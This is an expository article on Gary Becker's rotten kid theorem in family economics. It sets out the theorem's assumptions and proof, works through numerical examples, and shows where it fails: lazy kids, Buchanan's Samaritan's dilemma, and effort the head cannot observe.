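# Becker's Rotten Kid Theorem and the Conditions Under Which It Fails

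## What Becker claimed

In economics, the rotten kid theorem concerns a family in which one member, called the head, cares about the others and gives money to all of them. Under the theorem, the others will then find it in their own interest to maximize the family's total income, even if they care only about themselves. The theorem first appeared in *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974) by Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago. Becker credited the name to "the Barro family"; the economist Robert Barro had commented on his drafts. In this literature, a "kid" is anyone who receives gifts and is purely self-interested, so a spouse or a grandparent can be one.

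Economists have since found the result fragile. In *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (2005), an entry for a dictionary of economics, Theodore Bergstrom concludes that it fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism". Which concessions make it fail, and why, depends largely on Becker's assumptions.

### Two statements of the theorem

In 1974 Becker presented the theorem as the main and "somewhat unexpected" conclusion of his analysis of the family. If a head exists, he wrote, "other members also are motivated to maximize family income and consumption", even when their welfare "depends on their own consumption alone". Family income is the sum of what all members, including the head, earn before any gifts. The head is whichever member, regardless of age or sex, gives general purchasing power (money the recipient can spend on anything) to all the others because she cares about their welfare.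 A family may have no head because its members are all too selfish to give. Becker also allowed for the opposite case, in which everyone wants to give and nobody wants to accept.

Seven years later, in his book *A Treatise on the Family*, Becker stated the theorem in one sentence. Robert Pollak, in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (2002), quotes it: "Each beneficiary, no matter how selfish, maximizes the family income of his benefactor" and so "internalizes all effects of his actions on other beneficiaries". To internalize an effect is to weigh it as if it fell on oneself. Pollak, who describes himself as one of Becker's most persistent critics, adds that a reader might suspect him of leaving out the hypotheses, but he had quoted the whole theorem. The 1974 article does contain conditions, but they are scattered through the text, and Becker listed them only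 in the enlarged 1991 edition of the *Treatise*, after other economists had published counterexamples.

### What it takes to be a head

A person's utility measures how well off she is in her own judgment, and economists assume that she picks the available option with the highest utility. This does not imply that people are selfish. In his Nobel lecture, Becker (1992) described people as maximizing welfare "as they conceive it", whether they are selfish, loyal or spiteful.

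He used "altruistic" in a similarly thin sense. As Becker explained in *An Economic Analysis of the Family* (1986), a public lecture given in Dublin, parents are altruistic if their utility depends on the utility of their children. For a head with *n* kids this amounts to

U = W(x₀, u₁, …, uₙ)

where x₀ is the head's own consumption, u₁ to uₙ are the kids' utilities, and W rises whenever any of these rises. How fast it rises with each is left open. Pollak considers the case in which W is a weighted sum and observes that any positive weights will do, including weights that put nearly everything on the head herself. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum read Becker differently in 1995. She took him to mean a head who gives every member's interests the same consideration as his own, and she objected that men are often neglectful of their wives and children. Pollak thinks the word "altruism" misled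 her, since Becker never required equal concern.

A small weight can still matter, however, because it can leave the head with no gift to adjust. Suppose she wants to keep nine tenths of the family's income, whatever its size, and let her only kid have one tenth. She is an altruist in Becker's sense, though few people would call her generous. If the family earns $100,000 and the kid's own earnings account for $4,000 of that, she gives him $6,000. If his earnings account for $15,000, she gives him nothing, because he already has more than she would choose for him, and the theorem doesn't apply to him. Economists call a transfer "operative" when it is greater than zero. Becker's argument needs operative transfers to every kid, which is why he wrote of "sufficient" love.

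David Friedman, in *The Economics of Altruism*, describes how such a head decides how much to give. She gives money as long as one more dollar is worth more to her in the beneficiary's hands than in her own. Each dollar she gives makes her remaining dollars more valuable to her and the beneficiary's next dollar less valuable to her, and she stops when the two values are equal.

When the family of the nine-tenths head grows richer, the kid's tenth grows too. His well-being is therefore a normal good for the head, meaning that she chooses more of it when she has more to spend. (Becker's term was "superior good".) If it were not a normal good, the kid would have no reason to welcome a rise in family income.

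Becker's altruist also defers to the tastes of the people she cares about. Pollak gives the example of a wife who wants her husband to jog more and watch less television for his own good. She cares about him in the ordinary sense, but she is not altruistic in Becker's sense because she would override his judgment of what makes him happy. Pollak therefore prefers the clearer label "deferential preferences". Many parents are not deferential. Pollak notes that they will pay for college tuition or help with a house, but not pay for a Mercedes. Becker knew of such cases and called the favored items "merit goods". He warned in 1974 that his conclusions "can be quite different" when the giver cares about these. But he found that a gift earmarked for a merit good works just like cash if the kid is still spending some of his own money on it, because he can cut his own spending to offset the gift.

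### The argument

Becker began with a simpler result. Suppose the head gives money to everyone, and $1,000 of earnings shifts from one kid to another. Family income has not changed, so the head still prefers the same division of it. She gives $1,000 more to the kid who lost and $1,000 less to the kid who gained, and everyone consumes what they did before. By the same reasoning, the family provides a kind of insurance. When a disaster halves one member's income, the head gives that member more and cuts her own consumption and her gifts to the rest to pay for it.

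Suppose a selfish kid can take an action that lowers his own income by *b* and raises a sibling's by *c*. If *c* equals *b*, the action only shifts income within the family, and the head will undo it. If *c* is larger than *b*, family income rises. The head wants each kid to share in the increase, so she gives the kid who made the sacrifice more than he lost.

If *b* is $100 and *c* is $150, family income rises by $50. If the head prefers to keep half of any extra income and split the rest equally between the two kids, each kid should end up $12.50 ahead. She therefore raises her gift to the first kid by $112.50, cuts her gift to the sibling by $137.50, and keeps the remaining $25. She can make that cut only if she was already giving the sibling at least $137.50.

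In his 1986 lecture, Becker gave an example of a harmful action. A mother spends $200 on each of her children, Tom and Jane. Tom can do something that gains him $50 and loses Jane $100. If he does it, family income falls by $50, and his mother will want both children to bear part of the loss. She will cut her spending on Tom to less than $150 and raise her spending on Jane, but to less than $300. For instance, if she spent $60 less on Tom and $90 more on Jane, each child would be $10 worse off than if Tom had done nothing, and she would bear the other $30 of the loss. Tom foresees this, so he decides not to harm Jane.

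His mother need not be punishing him, or even know that Tom caused the change. According to Becker, she needs to know only how each child has ended up, but she must decide on her gifts after the children have acted. Becker called this having the "last word", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Jack Hirshleifer.

The kids also need foresight. Bergstrom sets out the reasoning as a two-stage game. In the first stage, the family members choose their actions, which determine the family's total income. In the second, the head divides that income. To solve the game, one first works out how the head would divide each possible income, then asks what a kid who knew this would do in the first stage. Such a kid sees that his own consumption rises and falls with the family's income, so he tries to make that income as large as possible. The formal proof follows the same steps, with assumptions strong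 enough to make each one valid.

If the argument is right, the outcome is both Pareto efficient and the head's first best. Pareto efficient means that no change could make one member better off without making another worse off. The head's first best is the outcome she would have picked had she controlled everyone's actions as well as the money. Efficiency alone would allow many ways of sharing the family's income, some of them much better for the kids. Pollak points out that, under Becker's conclusion, the family ends up with the one the head likes most. Becker made the same point by saying that the head would not change anyone's consumption even if she had dictatorial power, because she is already giving each member what she wants them to have.

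### Reading in bed

Becker argued that a head takes account not only of money but also of the direct effects that people who live together have on one another. A husband who is the head will read in bed only if the reading is worth more to him than the value he places on his wife's lost sleep. He will eat with his fingers only if he values the pleasure more than he minds his family's disgust. Becker added that when the husband does read, the wife also gains, because he more than makes up for her lost sleep with larger gifts. Becker offered this as an account of how manners develop.

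In 1974 both examples concerned the head's conduct. By 1981 Becker had extended them to the beneficiary. In the passage that Pollak quotes from the *Treatise*, the altruist "or his selfish beneficiary" puts down the book, or picks up the fork, under the same conditions. This is a larger step than it looks, because the argument about *b* and *c* is about dollars, and the head can reverse any shift of dollars exactly. The head can also compensate for lost sleep with money, but how much a dollar helps a tired person may depend on how tired that person is, and nothing in the argument rules that out. Bergstrom later built a counterexample from the bedroom case, in which the wife can have the reading light secretly disconnected.

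### No bargaining

Economists already had the Coase theorem, named after Ronald Coase, to explain how people who affect one another can still reach an efficient result. Steven Medema, in *The Coase Theorem at Fifty* (2015), finds little agreement among economists about exactly what it states. Becker gave his own version in a footnote, saying that when bargaining costs are negligible, family members can always get each other to maximize the family's opportunities through deals and side payments. Under Coase's theorem, the couple with the reading lamp would negotiate. She might offer to do the dishes if he turns it off, or he might pay her to let him read another chapter.

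Becker's couple have nothing to negotiate because the head already wants to make the payments. Becker used the word "automatically" to mark this difference from Coase. Coase's reasoning leads to an efficient outcome but, unlike Becker's, leaves open how the gain is divided, which would depend on the bargaining.

The word "automatically" depends on a strong assumption about how families behave, which Becker later stated explicitly: "no bargaining, commitment, or threats are allowed". Pollak, in *Family Bargaining with Altruism* (2022), explains that a wife therefore cannot reject an offer that would make her better off in the hope of a bigger one, and her husband cannot commit in advance to never improving on his first offer. The assumption also rules out a teenager sulking until the allowance goes up.

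### Why economists took notice

Becker published the theorem when economists were receptive to its subject. Philippe Fontaine, in *From Philanthropy to “Altruism”*, describes how the social crises of the 1960s had weakened economists' faith in the invisible hand, Adam Smith's image for how people who pursue their own gain in a market end up serving others. Economists grew more interested in how self-interested acts could add up to something socially desirable, and in unselfish behavior generally. They often treat Becker's article as the start of the interest in unselfish behavior, but Fontaine thinks this overlooks a good deal of earlier work, including Becker's own unpublished notes on philanthropy from 1961.

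Becker borrowed Smith's image, writing that enough love on the part of one member leads the others by an invisible hand to "act as if they too loved everyone". A family could therefore get by on much less affection than one might have thought. Bergstrom's *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) includes in the claim that the kids cooperate even if the head never commits herself to a scheme of rewards. An employer who wants effort from selfish workers usually needs a contract and some way of enforcing it, whereas Becker's head only has to keep giving as she pleases. Becker also applied the claim beyond kin, to a donor and the people who live partly on his gifts, a group he called a "synthetic 'family'".

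Becker expected selfish siblings to quarrel, each trying to convince the parents that he or she deserves the larger gift. But he claimed that they would not reduce the family's total income in the process.

The theorem also gave economists a reason to treat a household as a single person with one set of preferences, which they had long done without asking how several people come to act as one. If a family has a head and the theorem holds, her preferences are in effect the family's. An economist can then use her utility function and the family's total income to predict what the family will buy, without knowing which member earned the money.

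## Why the theorem holds in the simplest case

The theorem is easiest to prove for a family in which each member's welfare depends only on money. Bergstrom describes such a family in a few assumptions, and the proof uses nearly all of them.

### The game

The family has a head, numbered 0, and *n* selfish kids. There is a single consumption good, which one can think of as money, and member *i* consumes xᵢ of it. Each kid's utility is the amount he consumes, uᵢ = xᵢ, so work, leisure and his siblings' consumption don't affect it. The head's utility, u(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ), rises with everyone's consumption, including her own.

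In the first stage everyone chooses an action. Bergstrom writes *a* for the whole list of actions and mᵢ(a) for the income that member *i* earns as a result. A member's income depends on the whole list because what one person does can affect what another earns. A kid who takes the family car may cost his sister a day's wages. Family income is the sum

m(a) = m₀(a) + m₁(a) + … + mₙ(a)

In the second stage the head divides this total. Let xᵢ(y) be the amount that she would want member *i* to consume if the family had *y* to spend. To bring kid *i* up to that amount, she gives him

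tᵢ = xᵢ(m(a)) − mᵢ(a)

The parent controls only her own income, but she plans with the whole family's because every dollar a kid earns is a dollar she no longer needs to give him. His earnings therefore add as much to her budget as her own do. Becker called this larger budget her "social income".

Bergstrom adds two assumptions about the head. First, each kid's consumption is a normal good for her, so xᵢ(y) strictly increases with y. Second, her transfers are always operative, meaning that xᵢ(m(a)) is greater than mᵢ(a) for every kid and every list of actions open to the family, including those nobody chooses. He also assumes that incomes vary continuously with actions and that each member chooses from a closed and bounded set, but only to guarantee that family income has a maximum.

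### The proof

1. Start with the second stage. Whatever the family members have done, the head has m(a) to divide and wants kid *i* to consume xᵢ(m(a)). She can always arrange this, because each kid has earned less than she wants him to have. She only ever has to give money, never to take it.
2. Kid *i* therefore consumes mᵢ(a) + tᵢ, which is mᵢ(a) + xᵢ(m(a)) − mᵢ(a), or simply xᵢ(m(a)). His own income has canceled out.
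3. Since xᵢ(y) increases with *y*, kid *i* consumes more under one list of actions than under another exactly when family income is higher.
4. In the first stage, a kid who foresees all this picks the action that makes m(a) as large as possible, given what the others do.

The head also prefers a larger total family income, since she can then give everyone more. The outcome with the highest family income is therefore her first best.

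The fourth step leaves a small gap. Each kid maximizes family income given what the others do, but family income can still end up below the highest level possible. Suppose two siblings can each put $10 into a business that returns $50 if both invest and nothing if only one does. If neither expects the other to invest, neither will, because investing alone would lower family income by $10. Both investing is also an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only his or her own action), and the whole family prefers it. Bergstrom's definition of well-behaved kids excludes such cases by requiring the game to have only one equilibrium, which must be the outcome the head likes best. Gugl and Leroux (2015) adopt the same definition in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*.

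### A worked example

Take a head with two kids, count incomes in thousands of dollars, and let the head's utility be

ln x₀ + ln x₁ + ln x₂

where ln is the natural logarithm. With this function, a little more money for someone who already has *x* is worth 1/x per unit to the head. She moves money around until 1/x₀, 1/x₁ and 1/x₂ are equal, which happens only when all three consume the same amount. She therefore splits family income into equal thirds.

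The head earns 110 and each kid earns 20, for a total of 150. Everyone consumes 50, and the head gives each kid 30.

Now suppose kid 1 can give up 10 of his own income to raise kid 2's by 16, perhaps by turning down some shifts to drive her to a better job. Without the head, a selfish kid 1 would never do this unless kid 2 paid him. When the head makes transfers, the result is as follows.

| | Income before | Transfer before | Consumption before | Income after | Transfer after | Consumption after |
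|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 110 | −60 | 50 | 110 | −58 | 52 |
| Kid 1 | 20 | +30 | 50 | 10 | +42 | 52 |
| Kid 2 | 20 | +30 | 50 | 36 | +16 | 52 |
| Family | 150 | 0 | 150 | 156 | 0 | 156 |

Kid 1's transfer rises by 12, which replaces the 10 he gave up and adds 2, his third of the family's net gain of 6. Kid 2's transfer falls by 14, so she keeps only 2 of her extra 16. A third of the gain is a weak incentive, but kid 1 cares only about money, so he prefers 52 to 50.

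Kid 1 has no incentive to harm kid 2 for the same reason, as with Tom in Becker's example. If kid 1 raised his own income by 10 but reduced kid 2's by 16, family income would fall to 144 and everyone, including kid 1, would consume 48.

### What the head has to know

The formula for tᵢ contains only incomes, so the cause of an income change doesn't affect the transfers. If kid 2 loses 16 because a storm closes her shop, and kid 1 gets a raise of 10 in the same month, the head makes the same transfers as if kid 1 had caused both changes.

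In an example from Friedman, a change benefits the altruist by $5 and hurts the kid by $3. The altruist then raises the transfer by at least $3 but less than $5, whether the kid, a stranger or the weather caused the change. The kid, not the altruist, has to work out how his action will affect family income.

Friedman also imagines a boy who would enjoy kicking his little sister. If the kick is worth less to the boy, in dollars, than it costs his sister, he will lose more than he gains once the parent adjusts what each child gets. But a kick is not income, so the proof above covers this case only if the boy's pleasure and his sister's pain are exactly equivalent to changes in their incomes.

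The head needs to know what everyone has earned. Suppose kid 1 can hide 15 of his 20. She then sees a family income of 135 and brings everyone up to what she thinks is 45, but kid 1 really has 60. He keeps all of a hidden dollar but only a third of a visible one, so he would rather hide one dollar than openly earn two, and he no longer maximizes family income.

### When the head gives nothing

Now let the head earn 20, kid 1 earn 60 and kid 2 earn 10. The head would like all three of them to have 30 each, but kid 1 already has twice that and she cannot take money from him. She gives 5 to kid 2, so she and kid 2 each have 15.

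Kid 1 again has the chance to give up 10 so that kid 2 gains 16. If he did, the head would have an income of 20, kid 1 would have 50 and kid 2 would have 26. The head would now be the poorest and would give nothing, so kid 1 would be 10 worse off. He refuses, and the family forgoes a gain of 6. The head would much rather he had accepted, since her consumption would have risen from 15 to 20 and kid 2's from 15 to 26.

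How rich the head must be depends on how much she cares about the kids. If she wants to split everything equally among the three of them, each kid need only earn less than a third of family income. If she wants to keep 80 percent and give each kid 10 percent, each kid must earn less than a tenth, so she must earn more than 80 percent herself. In *The Economics of the Family*, Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) consider a couple who each care somewhat about the other. When one partner has most of the income, that partner gives money to the other and becomes "an effective dictator", because any other feasible allocation would make the giver worse off. Over a middle range of income splits, neither gives anything and the argument does not apply. They conclude that this version of the theorem requires both altruism and a very unequal split of income. That is reasonable for a couple who each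 put their own consumption well ahead of the other's, but a head who wants equal shares needs a much smaller income advantage.

Transfers must also remain operative after the kids act, not just at the start. Suppose again that incomes are 110, 20 and 20, and that kid 1 can raise his own income to 60 by an action that costs the head 60. Family income falls from 150 to 130. The head would now like everyone to have about 43, but she can only withdraw the 30 she was giving kid 1, so he keeps his 60 and is 10 better off than before. In general, a kid gains from an action that lowers family income whenever it brings him more than his entire transfer. This is why Bergstrom's condition has to cover every action the kids could take.

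Collins (2011), in *Rotten kids and altruism*, makes a related point about an example from a 1976 article by Becker. A selfish person can gain $800 by an action that costs an altruist $5,000. He will hold back if the altruist has been giving him more than $800, but not if the altruist has been giving him less. Collins doubts that a single altruist in a group of ten would give each member enough to matter, and this seems a serious problem for applying the theorem to large groups. Collins also objects that the selfish person would certainly go ahead if he gained $5,000 and the altruist lost $800. But that action would raise their combined income by $4,200, so the theorem also predicts that he would take it.

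### When a kid does not share in the gain

Suppose the head's utility is instead

x₀ + 50 ln x₁ + 50 ln x₂

An extra unit is now always worth 1 to her if she keeps it and 50/*x* if she gives it to a kid who has *x*, so she brings each kid up to 50 and keeps the rest. With incomes of 110, 20 and 20, everyone consumes 50, as before.

If kid 1 makes his sacrifice, family income again rises to 156, but both kids still consume 50 and the head keeps the extra 6. She gives 40 to kid 1 and 14 to kid 2. Her transfer replaces the income kid 1 gave up, so he ends up no better or worse off. He therefore has no reason to help or to avoid doing harm.

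It would be worse if the head wanted him to have less as the family grew richer. If she cut his consumption by 1 for every 6 that the family gained, the sacrifice would leave him with 49. He would refuse it and would gain by lowering family income.

The normal-good assumption holds for a wide class of heads, however. Gugl and Leroux point out that it holds whenever the head's utility is a sum of strictly concave terms, one for each member, so that every extra unit a member gets adds less than the one before. If such a head gave all of an increase to one member, a further unit would add less to her utility if it went to that member than if it went to anyone else, so she would do better to share the increase among them. This class includes the sum of three logarithms but not the function with x₀ by itself, in which each extra unit of the head's own consumption adds the same amount to her utility.

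### Who earns the money

The cancellation in the second step of the proof also explains Becker's result that shifting income within the family changes nobody's consumption. A kid consumes xᵢ(m), which depends on the family's total income and not on who earned it. Economists call this "income pooling".

For example, if the head earns 95 instead of 110 and kid 1 earns 35 instead of 20, the head gives 15 instead of 30 to kid 1, and everyone still consumes 50. Consumption stays the same as long as kid 1 earns no more than 50. If the head earned 70 and kid 1 earned 60, kid 1 would keep his 60, and the head would share the remaining 90 with kid 2, leaving them 45 each.

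Becker extended the argument across generations. If a government borrows money to spend on people alive today and taxes their descendants to repay it, parents who were already planning to leave bequests will leave larger ones, and nobody's consumption has to change. Likewise, if the government spends more on schools, parents will spend less of their own money on education. Economists often call this kind of neutrality Ricardian equivalence, as Browning and colleagues mention. It holds only if every generation leaves something to the next.

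He also applied it to charity, where the model makes a prediction that looks wrong. Friedman's *More on Altruism* describes an objection by Howard Margolis. A woman with an income of $100,000 gives $10,000 a year to the Red Cross because she cares about the people it helps. She then gets a $10,000 raise. If the Red Cross shares its money among ten thousand people, another $1,000 gives each of them ten cents, and they need the next ten cents almost as much as they needed the last. The model therefore predicts that she will donate nearly the whole raise, but real donors do not behave this way. Friedman concludes that Becker's model leaves out some of what people call altruism, but he considers it a strength that the model can be tested.

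Income pooling can also occur in a household where nobody is altruistic. Browning and colleagues discuss a result by the economist Peter Warr, in which two selfish people both contribute to something they share, such as heating. If income shifts from one to the other, the person who gained contributes more, the person who lost contributes less by the same amount, and both consume exactly what they did before. Yet the outcome is inefficient. Suppose each has an income of ½ and a utility equal to private consumption times the amount of heating. Each contributes ⅙, so they share ⅓ of heating, and each has private consumption of ⅓ and a utility of 1/9. If each had contributed ¼, both would have had a utility of 1/8. Finding income pooling therefore doesn't show that the family has a head, or that it is efficient.

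### Bad luck

Because the head pools the family's income, its members also share losses. If kid 1 falls ill and his income drops from 20 to 10, family income drops to 140 and everyone consumes about 46.7. His consumption falls by only about 3.3, because the head's gift to him rises from 30 to about 36.7.

Becker observed that a family member whose earnings are a negligible part of the family's income is almost fully insured against his own misfortunes. He thought extended families could be especially useful as insurance where people cannot buy it or where it is very expensive. Later work has looked at communities in which many people care about one another and there is no single head. In *Altruism and Risk Sharing in Networks*, Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez (2021) show that gifts provide efficient insurance if each person is linked to every other by a chain in which each cares about the next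 as much as about himself. In an earlier version, they found that altruistic gifts often mimic ordinary insurance even without such strong ties, in line with Becker's intuition.

Although insurance usually makes people less careful, a kid who bears only a third of his losses still takes enough precautions in this game, because he also bears only a third of what the precautions cost. If a lock costing 4 prevents a theft of 10, it lowers his own consumption by about 1.3 and saves him about 3.3, so he buys it. But this works only because he pays for the lock with money. If he had to guard the shop all night instead, the head would share out the income he saved, but only the kid would lose sleep.

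## Kids who choose how hard to work

A parent can give her kids money but not sleep or free time. Bergstrom used this difference to build a counterexample in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*. His "lazy rotten kids" decide how much to work before their parent distributes money. They work less than the parent would like, because a kid who earns less receives a larger gift.

### One kid with a hundred hours

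Suppose the head has an income of 100. Her only kid has 100 hours to divide between work and leisure, and an hour of work pays 1. If he consumes *c* and takes ℓ hours of leisure, his utility is

ln c + 0.5 ln ℓ

The head's utility is ln x₀ plus the kid's utility, where x₀ is again her own consumption. She values his leisure exactly as he does, so she is an altruist in Becker's sense.

If the head gives after seeing what the kid has earned, the kid has already taken his leisure and she can divide only money, which she splits equally. A kid who took ℓ hours off has earned 100 − ℓ, so the family has 200 − ℓ to spend and each of them consumes 100 − ℓ/2. Her gift is therefore ℓ/2. Each hour of leisure reduces the kid's earnings by 1 but increases her gift by 0.5.

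The kid foresees this and chooses ℓ to maximize

ln(100 − ℓ/2) + 0.5 ln ℓ

A little more leisure raises the kid's utility by 0.5/ℓ per hour, and the consumption he gives up for it lowers his utility by 0.5/(100 − ℓ/2) per hour. These are equal when ℓ is 66.7, so he works 33.3 hours. He receives a gift of 33.3, and he and the head each consume 66.7.

If the head controlled the kid's hours as well as the money, he would take 40 hours of leisure and earn 60. She would give him 20, and each of them would consume 80. She can reach this outcome without controlling his hours if she gives him 20 before he decides how much to work and nothing afterwards. He then has 120 to divide between consumption and leisure. Since consumption has twice the weight of leisure in his utility, he chooses 80 of consumption and 40 hours of leisure.

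The table also shows the outcomes when the head never gives anything and when she fixes her gift at 33.3.

| | Leisure | Earnings | Gift | Kid consumes | Head consumes | Kid's utility | Head's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 | 5.95 | 10.56 |
| Head gives after seeing earnings | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 6.30 | 10.50 |
| Gift fixed at 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 6.23 | 10.61 |
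| Gift fixed at 33.3 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 6.38 | 10.58 |

The kid prefers the outcome in which the head gives last to the one in which she fixes a gift of 20. He consumes less, but the extra 26.7 hours of leisure more than make up for it. However, the outcome in which the head gives last is Pareto inefficient, as the last row shows. If the gift stayed at 33.3 whatever he earned, the kid would choose to work 22.2 hours more and would be better off. The head would give the same amount of money as before, and she would be better off too, because she cares about him.

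They can't reach that outcome while the head chooses her transfer after the kid works. If he worked 55.6 hours, he would have 55.6 instead of 33.3, and she would give him only 22.2. He would consume 77.8, and his utility would be 6.25, which is less than he gets by working 33.3 hours.

The head does even worse by giving last than by never giving. Without her gift, the kid would work 66.7 hours and consume 66.7. With it, he consumes the same amount but works half as long, so the entire gift goes into his leisure. She values that leisure because he does, but less than she values what she gave up.

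### Why the head pays for idleness

The head in this example knows that her kid hasn't worked hard, and she counts his leisure as part of his well-being. But her gift depends on how much good another dollar would do him, and a dollar does more good for someone who has earned 33 than for someone who has earned 60.

Becker's conditions all hold here. The head gives after the kid has acted, she gives him a positive amount at every level of earnings, and she wants him to consume more when the family is richer. The example drops only the assumption that his utility depends solely on his money. When he works less, she needs less money to raise his utility by a given amount, and the exact condition on preferences rules this out.

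In the earlier family with two kids, a kid kept a third of any gain and bore a third of the cost. The lazy kid puts in all the effort of an hour's work but keeps only half the pay, so the head's generosity works like a 50 percent tax on his earnings.

Once kids value leisure, the test of the theorem is whether they choose what the head would have chosen for them, not whether they earn as much money as possible. The family could earn 200 if the kid worked all 100 hours, but nobody in the family would want that. It earns 160 in the head's first best and 133.3 when she gives last.

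Bergstrom's dictionary entry describes the case in which leisure and consumption are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. A kid with long holidays may have more use for travel money than one who works all summer. His leisure then directly raises the value of a dollar to him, in addition to leaving him poorer. The earlier example doesn't rely on this effect, because lower earnings are enough to bring him the larger gift.

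### Two lazy siblings

Suppose the head has a second kid with the same available hours, wage and tastes, whose utility she counts equally. If she divides the family's money after the kids choose their hours, she splits it into thirds, so each kid keeps only a third of an extra dollar. Each kid works 25 hours instead of the 62.5 she would choose for them, and all three family members consume 50.

The kids no longer gain from working less. If the head fixed a gift of 12.5 for each in advance, they would each take 37.5 hours of leisure, and everyone would consume 75. Each kid's utility would be 6.13 instead of 6.07. A single kid who works less takes money only from the head, but a kid with a sibling also takes money from the sibling, so both kids are worse off when both work less.

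Glazer and Kondo (2010), in *Governmental Transfers Can Reduce a Moral Hazard Problem*, describe the giver's generosity as a "common pool" on which the recipients draw. Their model is about how much the recipients save, but the rivalry is the same. They also consider a parent who says that she will give no more than $10,000 even to a child with no income. With one lazy kid, a cap of 20 would work as well as a fixed gift of 20. He would gain from extra leisure only until the gift reached the cap, when he would be taking the 40 hours the head wants. But he has to believe that she will keep to the cap, and if he took 66.7 hours anyway, she would want to give him 33.3. Glazer and Kondo suspect that many parents would find such a limit hard to keep, and suggest that a law can commit them to it.

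### The Samaritan's dilemma

A year after Becker's article, the economist James Buchanan described a similar problem for anyone who helps people in need. In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 1975, reprinted 2025), a Samaritan decides whether to help, and a recipient, whom Buchanan called a parasite, decides whether to work. Buchanan thought many social problems had this structure and attributed the difficulty to modern people's compassion.

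Buchanan distinguished an active form of the dilemma from a passive one. In both, the recipient prefers getting help to not getting it, and would rather be idle if he is helped and work if he isn't. The forms differ in what the Samaritan wants. The rankings below show the difference, with 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst.

| | Recipient | Active Samaritan | Passive Samaritan |
|---|---|---|---|
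| She helps, he works | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| She helps, he is idle | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| She doesn't help, he works | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| She doesn't help, he is idle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The active Samaritan wants to help no matter what the recipient does. The recipient knows this and stays idle. Acting first would not get her what she wants, because if she helps, he will be idle, and if she refuses, he will work but she will be even worse off. She could promise to help only if he works, but if he stayed idle anyway, she would much rather help him than let him go without.

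The passive Samaritan would rather not help a recipient who works, because he can manage without her. If she can refuse help before he decides whether to work, he works and she gets her best outcome. If he decides first, he stays idle, and she helps because she prefers that to leaving him idle without help.

A ProMarket column on the history of economic ideas describes Buchanan's essay as an argument about inequality, individual responsibility and "strategic courage". The Samaritan needs courage in the active form of the dilemma because she has to be willing to carry out a refusal that hurts her as well as the recipient.

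That Samaritan also differs from the altruist in Becker's theory. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, points out that the Samaritan, once she has given, still prefers the recipient to go to work although he prefers to stay in bed. Becker's altruist would defer to him. The active Samaritan must therefore care about his work for some reason other than his happiness. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* goes further and argues that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma, and that the explanation must include the displeasure of helping someone who gives nothing back. This seems right for the active form, but Dijkstra shows that altruism is enough for the passive form.

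### The lazy kid as a passive dilemma

In Dijkstra's version of the passive dilemma, the recipient can choose any amount of work *x* and the Samaritan any donation *y*. The Samaritan cares about the recipient's payoff U(y, x) and about what she has left after the donation. The recipient's payoff rises with the donation, but an extra dollar is worth less to him the more he works, because he already has more money. For any donation, some amount of work gives him the highest payoff.

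If the Samaritan gives first, the recipient works until a little more work would no longer raise his payoff, so that

∂U/∂x = 0

The Samaritan wants the same thing, because she cares about him and his work affects only himself. She can therefore choose the donation she likes best and let him decide how hard to work.

If the recipient works first, he also considers how the donation will respond. He stops when

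∂U/∂x + (∂U/∂y)(dy/dx) = 0

Dijkstra shows that the donation falls as the recipient works more, so dy/dx and the second term are both negative. The first term must then be positive, which means that when the recipient stops working, another hour would still make him better off if the donation stayed the same. In the example with 100 hours, dy/dx is −½, and the kid stops when the direct gain from another hour equals the value of the half dollar he would lose from his gift.

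Bergstrom's lazy kids play essentially the same game as the recipient in Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma, though Dijkstra notes that Bergstrom did not make this connection. It matters because Becker and Buchanan had seemed to give a benefactor opposite advice. Becker's head should act last so that she can reward the kids, while Buchanan's Samaritan should act first so that the recipient cannot manipulate her. A parent whose kid chooses how hard to work faces the Samaritan's dilemma, even if she meets all of Becker's conditions for a head.

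In the table of rankings, the passive Samaritan's loss is the recipient's gain, since both would prefer no other outcome, but this is only because each has two choices. *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra 2002), an earlier version of the article, proves that when work and donations can vary by small amounts, an altruist who acts last and misses her first best also ends up with a Pareto inefficient outcome.

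### When the head cannot see effort

So far the head has known exactly how much her kid worked, but parents of adult children often don't. Chami and Fullenkamp (1997), in *The Market Value of Family Values*, consider a parent who can't tell whether her child is out of work because he isn't trying or because jobs are scarce. If she decides on her gift after seeing his income, he gets "the benefit of the doubt", which gives him another reason not to try.

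A fixed gift solved the problem of the lazy kid, but it works less well when luck also affects earnings. Suppose a kid earns 80 with good luck and 20 with bad luck. Hard work raises his chance of earning 80 from 50 to 75 percent. His utility is ln *c*, minus 0.14 if he works hard. The head has 100, cares about him as before, and sees only what he earns.

If the family had no head, the kid would work hard, because doing so would raise his expected utility by (ln 80 − ln 20)/4, or about 0.35. The table shows what happens under three ways the head might give.

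| | Gift if he earns 20 | Gift if he earns 80 | Gain from hard work | Works hard? | Head's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head decides afterwards | 40 | 10 | 0.10 | No | 8.59 |
| Head promises partial help | 30 | 10 | 0.15 | Yes | 8.65 |
| Head gives a fixed sum | 20 | 20 | 0.23 | Yes | 8.62 |

If the head waits to see how the year turns out before choosing a gift, he brings the kid up to 60 after a bad year and 90 after a good one, a difference too small to make hard work worth the strain. A fixed gift keeps the kid working but gives him no extra help when he is unlucky. A promise of 30 in a bad year and 10 in a good one gives him some insurance and just enough reward for effort, and the head does better with it than with a fixed gift of any size.

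If she could see how hard he worked, she could do slightly better still by promising the full 40 and 10 on condition that he tries, which would raise her expected utility to 8.66. When his effort is hidden, she has to let him suffer some bad luck that neither of them could have prevented. The kid would prefer her to decide afterwards, because he then gets the most help without having to work hard.

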